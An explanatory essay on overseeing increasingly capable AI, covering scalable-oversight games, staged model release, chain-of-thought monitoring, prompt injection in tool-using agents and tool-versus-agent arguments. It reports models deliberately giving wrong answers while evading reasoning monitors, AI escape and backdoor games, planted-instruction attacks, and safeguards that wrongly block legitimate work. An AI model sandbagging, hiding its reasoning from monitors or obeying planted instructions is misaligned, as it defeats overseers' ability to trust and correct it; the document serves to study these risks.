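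The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and only if the predictor gives words their intended meaning. Suppose that in all the established facts the predictor has learned from, "the diamond is in the vault" was true exactly when a working camera would have shown it there. The predictor could then misinterpret the sentence as something like "a person who inspected the picture would see a diamond". After the thief had taken the diamond and taped up the photograph, it would confidently answer "true", which would be correct under that interpretation even though the diamond was gone.

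When someone at the talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this danger. He said he had arguments against such a drift in meaning but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare how the predictor and an ordinary language model use words. These would catch a concept that had drifted far from normal use. They are less likely to catch one that differs only in situations that neither the testers nor the language model can recognise, which are the situations ELK is about.

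Caution doesn't remove the difficulty either. A guardrail could block any action that looks dangerous under at least one of several possible meanings of "harm". If it considers every conceivable meaning, it will block almost every action and the system will be useless, but a list of meanings short enough to be practical may omit the right one. Choosing a list that is both safe and useful requires some assurance that the system's concepts match human ones, which is a large part of the problem Bengio hopes to avoid.

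## Keeping oversight adequate as the system becomes more capable

Developers often replace their models, and a check that works on one version may fail on the next, even if both only answer questions. The overseers may be as skilled as before, but the system is now further ahead of them in ability.

### What changes between versions

Wider knowledge makes expert review harder. A pharmacist can check an answer about two common drugs from memory, but an answer that combines genetics, chemistry and a trial published in Korean may need three specialists. Wider knowledge also makes the tests that developers use to compare versions less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, reports that Astra scored 58.3 on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.0. OpenAI thinks leading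 models are nearing the point where differences on this test are mostly noise. On a newer version built around clinicians' work, Astra scored 64.7 and Sol scored 60.5.

Longer reasoning makes it harder to follow how a model reached its answer. A model can write 32,000 tokens (word fragments) on a single hard problem. That is roughly 24,000 words, which would take a person an hour and a half to read, so in practice another model has to read it. A more capable model may also solve easier problems without writing down any reasoning for overseers to check.

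As models get better at predicting what readers will like, ratings and user trials become weaker evidence that an answer is true. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. If a system stores information about its users, developers cover less by testing it once for all users, because the same question can produce a different answer for each person.

All this happens while readers are checking less, since people grow less careful with a system that is usually right.

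### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change as the system becomes stronger. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. Each player gets an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players by their results against each other. The Guard's chance of winning is

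1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the number of points by which Houdini's rating exceeds the Guard's. With equal ratings the chance is 50%. If Houdini leads by 400 points, it is 1/11, or about 9%. An overseer who stays the same while each new version gains 100 points would see its chance fall from 50% to 36%, 24%, 15% and 9% over four versions.

These ratings apply to one game, so Engels and colleagues compared them with a measure of general ability, each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rise steadily, then level off once the model plays perfectly. They tested this with a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always stops at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, so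 greater intelligence doesn't help beyond that point. The models' results roughly followed the expected curve.

They then had language models play four games that are closer to real oversight. The last column below gives the Guard's estimated chance of success when Houdini leads by 400 points in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
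| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, random play almost never wins. More encouragingly for debate, more capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at beating them. An organisation that improves its judges should therefore get somewhat better oversight from debate.

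In Backdoor Code, by contrast, Houdini's rating rose faster than the Guard's as general ability increased. This is less alarming than it sounds, because more capable models were better at writing hidden faults that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to fool the Guard.

#### Overseeing in steps

Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages in the table from fitted curves rather than measuring them directly. They assumed that the overseer uses nested scalable oversight with the best number of steps. In this process, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks an even stronger one.

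Whether steps help depends on which side has the easier job. Suppose catching a lie is so much easier than telling one that a Guard leads an equally able Houdini by 600 points, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. The first Guard's general ability is 800 points below that of the target Houdini. In a single step, Houdini leads by 200 points and the Guard succeeds 24% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, the Guard leads by 400 points in each and succeeds 91% of the time. All four steps have to work, so the overall chance of success is 0.91⁴, or about 68%.

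If the game is even, so that equally able players have equal ratings, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, but splitting it into two 200-point steps lowers the success rate to 6% (0.24 × 0.24). Nested oversight can therefore extend an advantage the overseer already has, but it can't create one.

#### What the games leave out

Language models played every Guard, so the results don't directly measure how well human overseers would do. Researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, but a model that learned to deceive during training might do it differently. The debaters always argued against each other, but two advanced systems might work together to mislead the judge. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer, and the escapes in Wargames happened only in stories narrated by a third model.

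The calculation for several steps also assumes that the steps are independent. If the first Guard wrongly approves a dishonest model, that model becomes the next Guard, and its verdicts can't be trusted.

Real overseers can use methods the games don't include, such as asking the same question a hundred times, examining the model's activations, or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often oversight of a real product would fail.

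### Testing and releasing a new version

Developers manage the gap between a system's capability and their oversight of it by testing each version before they let more people use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in isolation from the internet. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to the public. The company must review the model's safety before moving it to the next stage.

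The reviews compare test results with thresholds the company has published in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level in each area of risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

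GPT-6 Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026:

1. In August, OpenAI announced early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had also paused some training for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in.
2. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have met the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two unknown flaws along the way.
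3. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. It placed the model at High for biology and chemistry, and below High for the ability to improve AI systems.
4. On 3 September, it began the release and published the system card. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity abilities first.
5. OpenAI kept monitoring the model in use and revised the card three times that month.

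Most of these thresholds concern what a model could do with tools or for a malicious user, and a system could stay well below all of them while giving bad medical advice. The card therefore also covers ordinary answers. On conversations in which users had reported factual errors, Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor. OpenAI corrected the health test scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the grading criteria. Astra's raw score on the clinicians' version was 68.2, with an average answer of 3,185 characters. Subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 gives the reported score of 64.7.

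OpenAI's revisions show why testing has to continue after release. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's health scores because someone had set up the original tests wrongly. Two weeks earlier, it had added a warning that a model with no failures in a test may still be unreliable in other settings.

Outside testers had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also said that limited time had restricted its analysis. A longer arrangement began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside groups that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

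Staged release also has drawbacks for users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity.

The main weakness of the process is that the developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. OpenAI has sometimes held back a model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. But outsiders can't easily use the published scores to tell whether oversight is falling behind, because OpenAI changes its tests, graders and policies over time and warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards directly.

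How often a developer repeats the cycle matters too. Engels and colleagues point out that even a small risk adds up if a single failure can't be undone. If each round of oversight has a 5% chance of such a failure, the chance of avoiding one falls below half after 14 rounds, which takes three and a half years at one round every three months, or seven years at one every six months.

### Reading a model's reasoning

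Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can show overseers things that the answer doesn't. If a model writes that the user seems to want a yes, and then answers yes, a reader has good reason to suspect flattery. A second model, called a monitor, can read the reasoning behind every answer and flag suspicious cases.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model tends to write down what matters and can't easily change the text to suit its readers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) gave encouraging evidence on the second condition. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially less informative to monitors than that of earlier models.

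#### Shorter and less revealing reasoning

In OpenAI's tests, a model performs a task, then a monitor answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor receives only the model's reasoning, only its actions and final answer, or all of these. OpenAI scores the monitor on how often it detects the behavior in question and how often it correctly reports that the behavior is absent.

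When the monitor could see only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Astra often left out the evidence the monitor needed and sometimes wrote no reasoning at all. When Astra wrote longer reasoning, most of the difference disappeared.

One of the exceptions is especially relevant to question-answering. In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", a deliberate change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that seemed independent of the change. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore tend to miss the influence. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did, so the decline doesn't affect every kind of evidence. An overseer can also compare answers to the original and changed prompts, as in the test for sycophancy,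 without relying on the reasoning.

#### Control over the reasoning

OpenAI also tested whether models could follow arbitrary instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating uppercase and lowercase letters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between reasoning of similar length. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%.

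In one example, the models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" but were told to think about anything else. The two older models discussed the instruction and then speculated about the answer anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly.

It could do this because it didn't need to write anything to find the answer. AISI measured this ability with mathematics competition problems that models had to answer without any written reasoning. It reports each result as a time horizon, meaning how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

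#### Deliberately wrong answers

In a further test relevant to systems that only answer questions, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on purpose on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then read the reasoning behind the answers that had changed from right to wrong. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system, which also had the answers, caught almost none from either model.

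Systems without tools can do less direct harm than agents, but they also give overseers less evidence of intent. An agent's actions can reveal that it is misbehaving. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that received Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all its attempts at sabotage. But a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether the model lacked the knowledge or answered wrongly on purpose.

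There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide its mistakes. When it told the model only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, the monitor caught about as many mistakes as before. Second, Astra couldn't hide long calculations. When OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard mathematics problems that needed at least 1,000 tokens of output while doing another task, a monitor with access to everything always detected it. Written reasoning is therefore still a useful check on problems too hard to solve without it, but Astra can solve many more problems without it than its predecessor could.

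#### Whether the decline will continue

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text before any further training could do more without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make the reasoning easier to control. The researchers call these imperfect measures of how well monitoring works, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

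The architectural changes are the most controversial cause, because developers choose them. Astra uses "looped" transformers, which pass text through the same layers of the network several times and so do more computation before writing each word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A company that gives up an efficient design to keep reasoning readable may fall behind competitors that don't, so companies would find a shared standard easier to keep than a promise each made alone.

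OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are well behaved. One alternative is to monitor activations. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a four-layer system for monitoring agents that starts with activation monitoring. Probes that use little compute screen most activity, a model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent examines the cases that still look suspicious. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through.

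The same arrangement would suit a system that only answers questions, and the random sample is its most useful part. If the reviewer finds 10 bad answers in the 5% sample, the probes probably passed about 200 in total. This estimate depends on the reviewer recognising bad answers, but not on the model having written down its reasoning.

### Freezing a model between reviews

Every test described so far relies on people using the same model that the testers examined. Suppose testers put 3,000 randomly chosen questions to a model and find no dangerous answers. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of its answers to similar questions are dangerous. This result still applies next month if the developer freezes the model, so that its parameters don't change during use. But if the model learns from its users every night, the result soon describes an outdated version. Repeating the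 test every night would take more than a million questions a year, and someone would have to judge all the answers.

Manheim and Homewood give a more general version of the argument. In control theory, the engineering discipline behind thermostats and autopilots, a controller needs a known system and enough feedback. They add that overseers need to understand how a system responds to different kinds of change. These requirements are easier to meet with a frozen model, because investigators can reproduce a bad answer, try a correction and compare the model before and after.

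Freezing a model has limits because its information goes out of date, and a medical model may become less accurate when hospitals buy new scanners. Gaube and colleagues list this kind of decline, called model drift, among the main difficulties of overseeing AI, along with the shrinking time between development and use. Freezing also doesn't help if reviewers look for the wrong faults, as OpenAI's did before the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

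A product can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. The system prompt can also change overnight, as GPT-4o's did. To freeze a system properly, a developer has to keep the model, system prompt, filters and any searchable documents unchanged, and record which combination produced each answer.

#### Continual learning

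A model that keeps learning while in use could stay up to date and stop repeating mistakes. But each change creates a new version that nobody has reviewed, and gradual drift may never be large enough on any one day to set off an alarm. If the model learns from how people react to its answers, it also has an incentive to influence them, which consequence invariance is supposed to prevent.

Developers can get most of the benefit by updating in batches. They collect new information and corrections while the old version stays in use, then train a candidate, freeze it and test it before replacing the old version. On a monthly schedule, however, a known error stays in place for two weeks on average, plus the time needed for tests. For urgent errors, a developer can withhold answers on the affected subject until the next version is ready.

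#### Stored memory

A chatbot's answers can also change while its parameters stay frozen. If it saves notes about its users and reads them before answering, its answers depend on text that the testers never saw. Even 20 yes-or-no facts about a user can combine in more than a million ways. Testing with an empty memory covers only one case, which no longer applies to regular users.

Memory also makes complaints harder to investigate, because a bad answer may appear only for the person who reported it. If a system has learned to please people, memory gives it more information to use for that purpose, such as which arguments persuaded a particular user last time.

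Memory of past conversations can also help overseers. In some dangerous conversations about self-harm or violence, no single message shows what the user intends. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and a system that forgot everything could not do this.

Developers can reduce the problem by testing with realistic sets of notes, saving a copy of the notes with each answer, and letting users read and delete them. They can also ask the same question with the memory on and off and compare the answers. Some differences are legitimate. For example, a remembered allergy should change the advice about which drug to take, but not the answer to whether the drug works for other people. If a user's remembered opinions change that second answer, the system is telling the user what they want to hear.

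## What changes when the system is given tools

A saved note about a user can change a chatbot's answers. Connecting the chatbot to other software can change far more, because the chatbot then receives text that nobody tested it on and may be able to carry out its own suggestions. A tool here means a program that a model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator. Karnofsky's "tool AI" instead meant a whole system that only displays its results.

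### One question, four systems

Suppose 2,000 of a clinic's patients take the same drug. This spring the regulator cut the recommended maximum from 40 mg a day to 20 mg. 1,500 patients take 20 mg or less, 400 take 40 mg and 100 take 60 mg, so 500 now exceed the limit. The clinic's manager asks an AI system which patients are above the limit. The table compares four versions of the system. Each version keeps the abilities of the one above it.

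| Version | New input | What it can now affect | New failure | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | The question alone | What the manager believes | It gives the old limit, learned in training | A pharmacist compares the answer with the current label |
| Search | Search results and web pages | Outside services that receive its queries | It repeats a false or outdated page, or follows an instruction planted in one | Someone opens the cited page and checks who issued it and when |
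| Code execution | A copy of the prescription records, and the output of its own programs | Files and computing time | Its program runs smoothly but picks the wrong patients | Staff try the program on patients whose doses they have worked out by hand |
| Editing records | Confirmations from the records system and replies from patients | Prescriptions, and so patients | A wrong change takes effect before anyone reads it | Staff approve each change, and a log lets them restore the old dose |

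Without tools, the model can't read the records, so it can only offer a rule, such as "anyone taking more than 40 mg". Staff have to apply the rule themselves, and this one is wrong for the 400 patients who take exactly 40 mg.

Search can overcome the limit, but the queries go to an outside company. If the manager's question includes a patient's name, the model may send it to that company. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, gives personal data sent to a search service as an example of a privacy failure. A simple filter can remove names before a query leaves the clinic.

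Running code saves staff from going through 2,000 records, but mistakes in the code are hard to spot from the list of names it produces. Suppose the records store the strength of each tablet separately from the number of tablets. A program that reads only the strength would miss a patient who takes 40 mg a day as two 20 mg tablets. If the program works on a copy of the records, with no internet connection, the worst it can do is produce a wrong list.

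Until the system can edit records, somebody has to read that list before it can affect a patient. This step matters even when the list is accurate, because a specialist may have deliberately prescribed 40 mg for one patient and explained why in a letter the system didn't have.

### How an early error spreads

Suppose the search returns an old page that gives the limit as 40 mg. The model then writes a program that correctly finds the 100 patients who take more than 40 mg, all of whom take 60 mg. Staff test the program on a few patients, using the same limit, and it passes. The system lowers those 100 prescriptions to 40 mg, tells the patients that their dose is now safe, and marks all 2,000 records as reviewed.

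All 500 patients who were above the true limit are still above it. Next month's check may skip them because their records are marked as reviewed.

Every step after the search worked as intended. The staff tested the program against the number it had received, but nobody compared that number with the label, which would have taken a minute before the program ran. The clinic now has to go through its records and contact 100 people who were falsely reassured. It is therefore best to check a fact where it first enters the process, especially if many later steps depend on it.

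Syed and colleagues describe the same mechanism in general terms, in which a hallucination leads to an incorrect tool call that affects later steps, but they don't measure how often this happens. Tools can also expose errors. If the records system displays a warning for doses above 20 mg, a model that reads it may detect the conflict and search again.

### False and outdated pages

A model with access to accurate pages won't necessarily use them. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six leading models on an artificial internet in which the researchers controlled every page. When the researchers put one plausible false article at the top of the search results, the models' accuracy collapsed, even though the models could open as many truthful pages as they liked. The models did little further searching, and their stated confidence poorly matched their accuracy. The experiment did not measure how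 often real search engines rank a false page first.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models connected to search often answer from snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result, without opening the pages. The test questions included facts that had changed, such as the contents of American drug labels. In the clinic's case, a snippet could show the old 40 mg limit while the full page gives the new one.

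This may partly explain why sourcing was the most common problem in the EBU and BBC's 2025 audit of answers about news. A developer can require the model to open a page before citing it and to show the page's date. Checking a second source also helps, unless its claim comes from the first.

### Planted instructions

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved pages as one stream of text. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places text in a web page, email or document, hoping that a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Syed and colleagues say that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

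The damage a planted instruction could do depends on the system's other tools. If the clinic's system can only search and answer, the instruction might lead it to distort the answer or put private details into a search query. If the system can also edit prescriptions, the instruction might lead it to change one.

Syed and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark in which attacks succeeded against a GPT-4-based agent in about a quarter of cases. Newer models are still vulnerable. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks and 56 kinds of attack, in 41,824 runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks worked, and greater capability alone did not make a model more resistant. The models rarely refused openly, so an overseer can't rely on refusal messages to identify hostile pages.

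Developers now test for this repeatedly. The security company Gray Swan has held six rounds of a public competition since late 2025, with British and American government institutes and major developers as partners. Contestants look for text they could plant to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or making an unintended payment, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Repeated rounds are useful because a defence that stops earlier attacks may fail against new ones.

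Researchers have tried several defences, all of which have drawbacks:

- Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority over text from elsewhere. This reduces the risk without removing it, and most tests used models that were not acting as agents.
- They can mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. This works in controlled tests, but it may not hold up when an agent repeatedly retrieves and rewrites hostile text.
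- Filters can look for suspicious content. *INFUSE* found that filters designed for chat worked poorly on instructions embedded in an agent's surroundings.
- Stricter written instructions were the most effective single defence in *INFUSE*, but their effect on the agent's usefulness varied from model to model.
- A separate model can read the untrusted pages without access to the main system's instructions. This is effective but makes it harder to combine information from several sources.
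- Hard limits can rule out certain actions whatever the model concludes. They give strong guarantees and make the agent less flexible.

The clinic could use the separate-reader defence by having one model read web pages and pass on only a figure in milligrams. Like the low-bandwidth oracle's short list of answers, that figure can't carry a planted instruction. A false figure would get through, though, so someone would still have to check the label.

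Syed and colleagues conclude that these defences reduce the risk but do not solve the problem. They also warn against ranking the defences by their published results, because the studies used different agents, attacks and definitions of success.

### How a scaffold makes an agent

The version of the clinic's system that edits records can use exactly the same model as the version with no tools. The difference lies in the scaffold, which runs a loop:

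1. The scaffold sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a request for the next step.
2. The model returns text, such as a request to search for the current maximum dose.
3. The scaffold recognises this as a tool call, runs the search and adds the result to the text.
4. It sends the longer text back to the model and asks for the next step again.
5. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is finished, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

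In this loop, the model only answers what should happen next. "Lower this patient's dose to 20 mg" is advice when a doctor reads it, but it becomes an order if the scaffold carries it out. The model doesn't need to store its plan between steps, because the scaffold sends it the goal and everything done so far each time.

A predictor that returns only probabilities needs slightly more code, as the chess classifier did. The scaffold could query it for the probability that each of several plans will bring all 500 patients within the limit by Friday. Suppose the predictor gives 40% for sending letters, 70% for telephoning and 95% for changing the prescriptions without telling anyone. Code that always picks the highest number will change the prescriptions secretly. The preference for speed over consent came from whoever wrote the code, and the predictor may have been honest and correct about all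 three plans.

A scaffold can also query the system about what an expert pharmacist would do next, then carry out the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a model of human text often behaves like an agent when its context sets a goal, because the people it imitates are agents. They suggest that a public version of the Scientist AI should refuse questions about how agents would behave. They propose this to prevent misuse, but it would also block this way of building an agent. A scaffold could still rank plans, because that requires only questions about what each plan would cause.

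### LawZero's reply and its limit

LawZero accepts that some systems will need to search, use tools and take other actions. It wants separate, auditable code, the scaffold, to do this behind a guardrail that uses the predictor's estimates of harm. In an example from *AI Safety*, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before installation. In the clinic, the predictor might estimate a 12% chance that the secret changes would cause serious harm and a 1% chance that the telephone calls would. If the limit were 2%, the scaffold would have to make the telephone calls.

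If the scaffold is a short loop that carries out whatever the model suggests, an auditor could read all of its code and learn almost nothing about what the system will do, because the model makes all the choices. Bengio and colleagues therefore require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes. An example would be "Of the plans with at least a 60% chance of success, choose the one least likely to cause harm."

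They also expect their design to give some protection against planted instructions. The predictor's data record a hostile sentence as text that appeared on a particular page, which makes it evidence about the page and not an order. They leave this defence to future work and acknowledge that it doesn't rule out attacks on the training data or on the system that makes the records. It also wouldn't protect an ordinary language model that the scaffold uses to write plans. If that model followed a planted instruction, the guardrail would have to catch the resulting action.

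The theorem about the predictor does not cover agents built on it, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work. In July 2026, LawZero described agentic extensions as part of its current research.

Stopping an agent can be harmful. When a guardrail withholds an answer, a clinic's records stay as they were. But if it stops an agent that has changed 250 of the clinic's 500 prescriptions and told none of the patients, people will receive unfamiliar doses without an explanation. Bengio and colleagues say an agent needs a cautious default action for when the guardrail rejects its proposal. Somebody has to work out that action for each kind of task.

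Agents can also test the guardrail more often than a person asking questions does. Suppose a scaffold generates only dangerous plans, and the predictor wrongly approves one in 200. A single plan has a 0.5% chance of getting through. If the errors are independent and the scaffold keeps proposing new plans until one passes, the chance that one gets through within 1,000 attempts is over 99%. This can happen without any intent to evade the guardrail, because programs normally retry after a rejection. Developers could limit the number of attempts and alert a person after several rejections.

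### Gwern's case against tools

Agents may outcompete tool AIs even if tool AIs are safer. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will be more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic argument is that people slow the machine down. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and the machine becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

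1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

When h is one half, a machine that is ten times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster, and no machine can more than double the job's speed. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where such a delay would be crippling.

A person may eventually make the results worse too. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess engines. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, were increasingly deciding games.

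Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to do. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works, and each test gives a clear result. A system that can choose each test will halve the remaining range every time and finish in 10 tests. If someone else picks the doses at random, it will need about 1,500 tests on average to see both the lowest dose that works and the one just below it. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

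Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by answering and doing nothing else, so it should never do worse than a tool. This holds only if the agent has learned when acting helps.

The products companies had deployed by late 2026 partly support the economic argument. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, several leading developers are sponsoring Gray Swan's latest contest, which targets agent products already in use. So companies are releasing agents while every known defence against planted instructions is incomplete, as one would expect if commercial pressure were strong. But agents have not displaced systems that answer questions. About 7% of people who follow the news online, and 15% of those under 25, get news from AI assistants, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The adoption of agents also doesn't show that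 they are more profitable once their accidents are counted.

The evidence for the argument about intelligence is stronger, but most of it concerns choices that stay inside the computer. Gwern's examples include choosing which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which data to train on. AlphaGo's games against itself affected nothing outside the program. A system can do all this and still give people only an answer. OpenAI's model, for example, spent hours of computing on each mathematical result and produced a manuscript. These examples are much better support for letting a system compute freely than for letting it edit a clinic's records.

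Confining a system's choices to the computer doesn't remove every risk. Training a system to win gives it a goal, in LawZero's sense, even if it has few ways to act on the world. The Scientist AI avoids this, but its learning is somewhat limited as a result. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, when two theories fit the existing evidence equally well, it averages their predictions and does not look for an experiment that would decide between them.

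Gwern's assumption matters because having more actions available helps only a system that uses them well. The models in *The Synthetic Web* could have searched further and found the truth, but they rarely did.

### Armstrong's case that tools recommend agency

Armstrong, who helped design the counterfactual oracle, gives a different reason why tools may not remain tools. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, which include the tool itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal, and this plan becomes better as the tool becomes more capable.

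The plan could turn the tool into an agent without stating that aim. It could be a complicated set of instructions that has this result as a side effect. It could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong considers an indirect way of making it an agent.

Suppose the clinic's manager asks for the quickest way to bring 500 patients within the limit. The quickest way may be to let the system edit the prescriptions. A tool that ranks plans by speed would recommend this without wanting power or hiding anything. Armstrong also suggests that a tool might conceal the plan's real purpose, but it would need preferences of its own to do that.

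Some readers of Armstrong's essay objected that tools are passive, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop will do so. That is a good reply if the task is to make a fixed number of paperclips, but it is less convincing if the task is to recommend a plan, because the tool can stop as instructed after recommending one that gives it more power. Another objection is that ordinary software has improved for decades without recommending a larger role for itself. But newer systems, unlike ordinary software, can consider open-ended plans in which they could play a part.

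The nearest available test of Armstrong's argument is *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models repeatedly ranked AI first when asked for recommendations in several domains. This is weak evidence for the argument, because the options concerned AI as a field, not a model's own access to records or money, and enthusiasm for AI in the training text could explain the result.

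A simpler explanation for the spread of agents is that people add tools because each one is useful. One reader of Armstrong's essay asked how to prevent this when every small addition seems like a good idea at the time. The clinic's four versions develop in this way. The manager has a good reason for each upgrade, so the system never needs to ask for more power.

Armstrong's indirect route is also plausible with current systems. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment followed about 80% of the wrong answers they received. If the clinic's staff approve every change the system suggests, patients are no safer than if the system made the changes alone. As precautions, the clinic could ask only for plans that fit within the system's existing permissions and have someone other than the manager decide whether to extend them.

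### The case for staying with tools

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as an opposing view, argues that specialised tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. One argument for tools is that a human check is often a small burden compared with the harm it prevents.

A pharmacist who spends one minute on each of the clinic's 500 changes needs 8 hours and 20 minutes to review them all. If 2% of the changes are wrong and the pharmacist catches eight of those ten, the review takes about an hour for each wrong prescription avoided, which most clinics would consider worthwhile. By the same calculation, automation is the better choice if mistakes are trivial, as with meeting times, or if the reviewer rarely catches them.

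Syed and colleagues similarly propose matching safeguards to the consequences of failure. They put healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems in the highest of four tiers because failures there may cause irreversible harm. Financial accounts and software releases come next, followed by scheduling and research assistance, with information retrieval and drafts that a person reviews at the bottom. They warn that deployment often moves faster than risk assessment, so organisations use safeguards designed for the lower tiers in the higher ones.

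The clinic can also keep most of the benefit without letting the system act alone. With search and a program that works on a copy of the records, the clinic gets its list of 500 names within minutes. If typing the changes takes too long, the system could draft them for a pharmacist to sign. A hard limit could allow the system only to lower doses, for at most 20 patients a day, which would contain an error or a planted instruction even if nobody noticed it at first. Such limits are hard to design for open-ended work, because someone has to foresee which actions would be unsafe.

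The case for choosing question-answering systems over agents is weakest where delay does harm. A trading firm that waits a minute for approval will lose to one that doesn't, and a warning system for a power grid may have only seconds to prevent a blackout. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions can compete more easily if its rivals have to pay for the accidents their agents cause.

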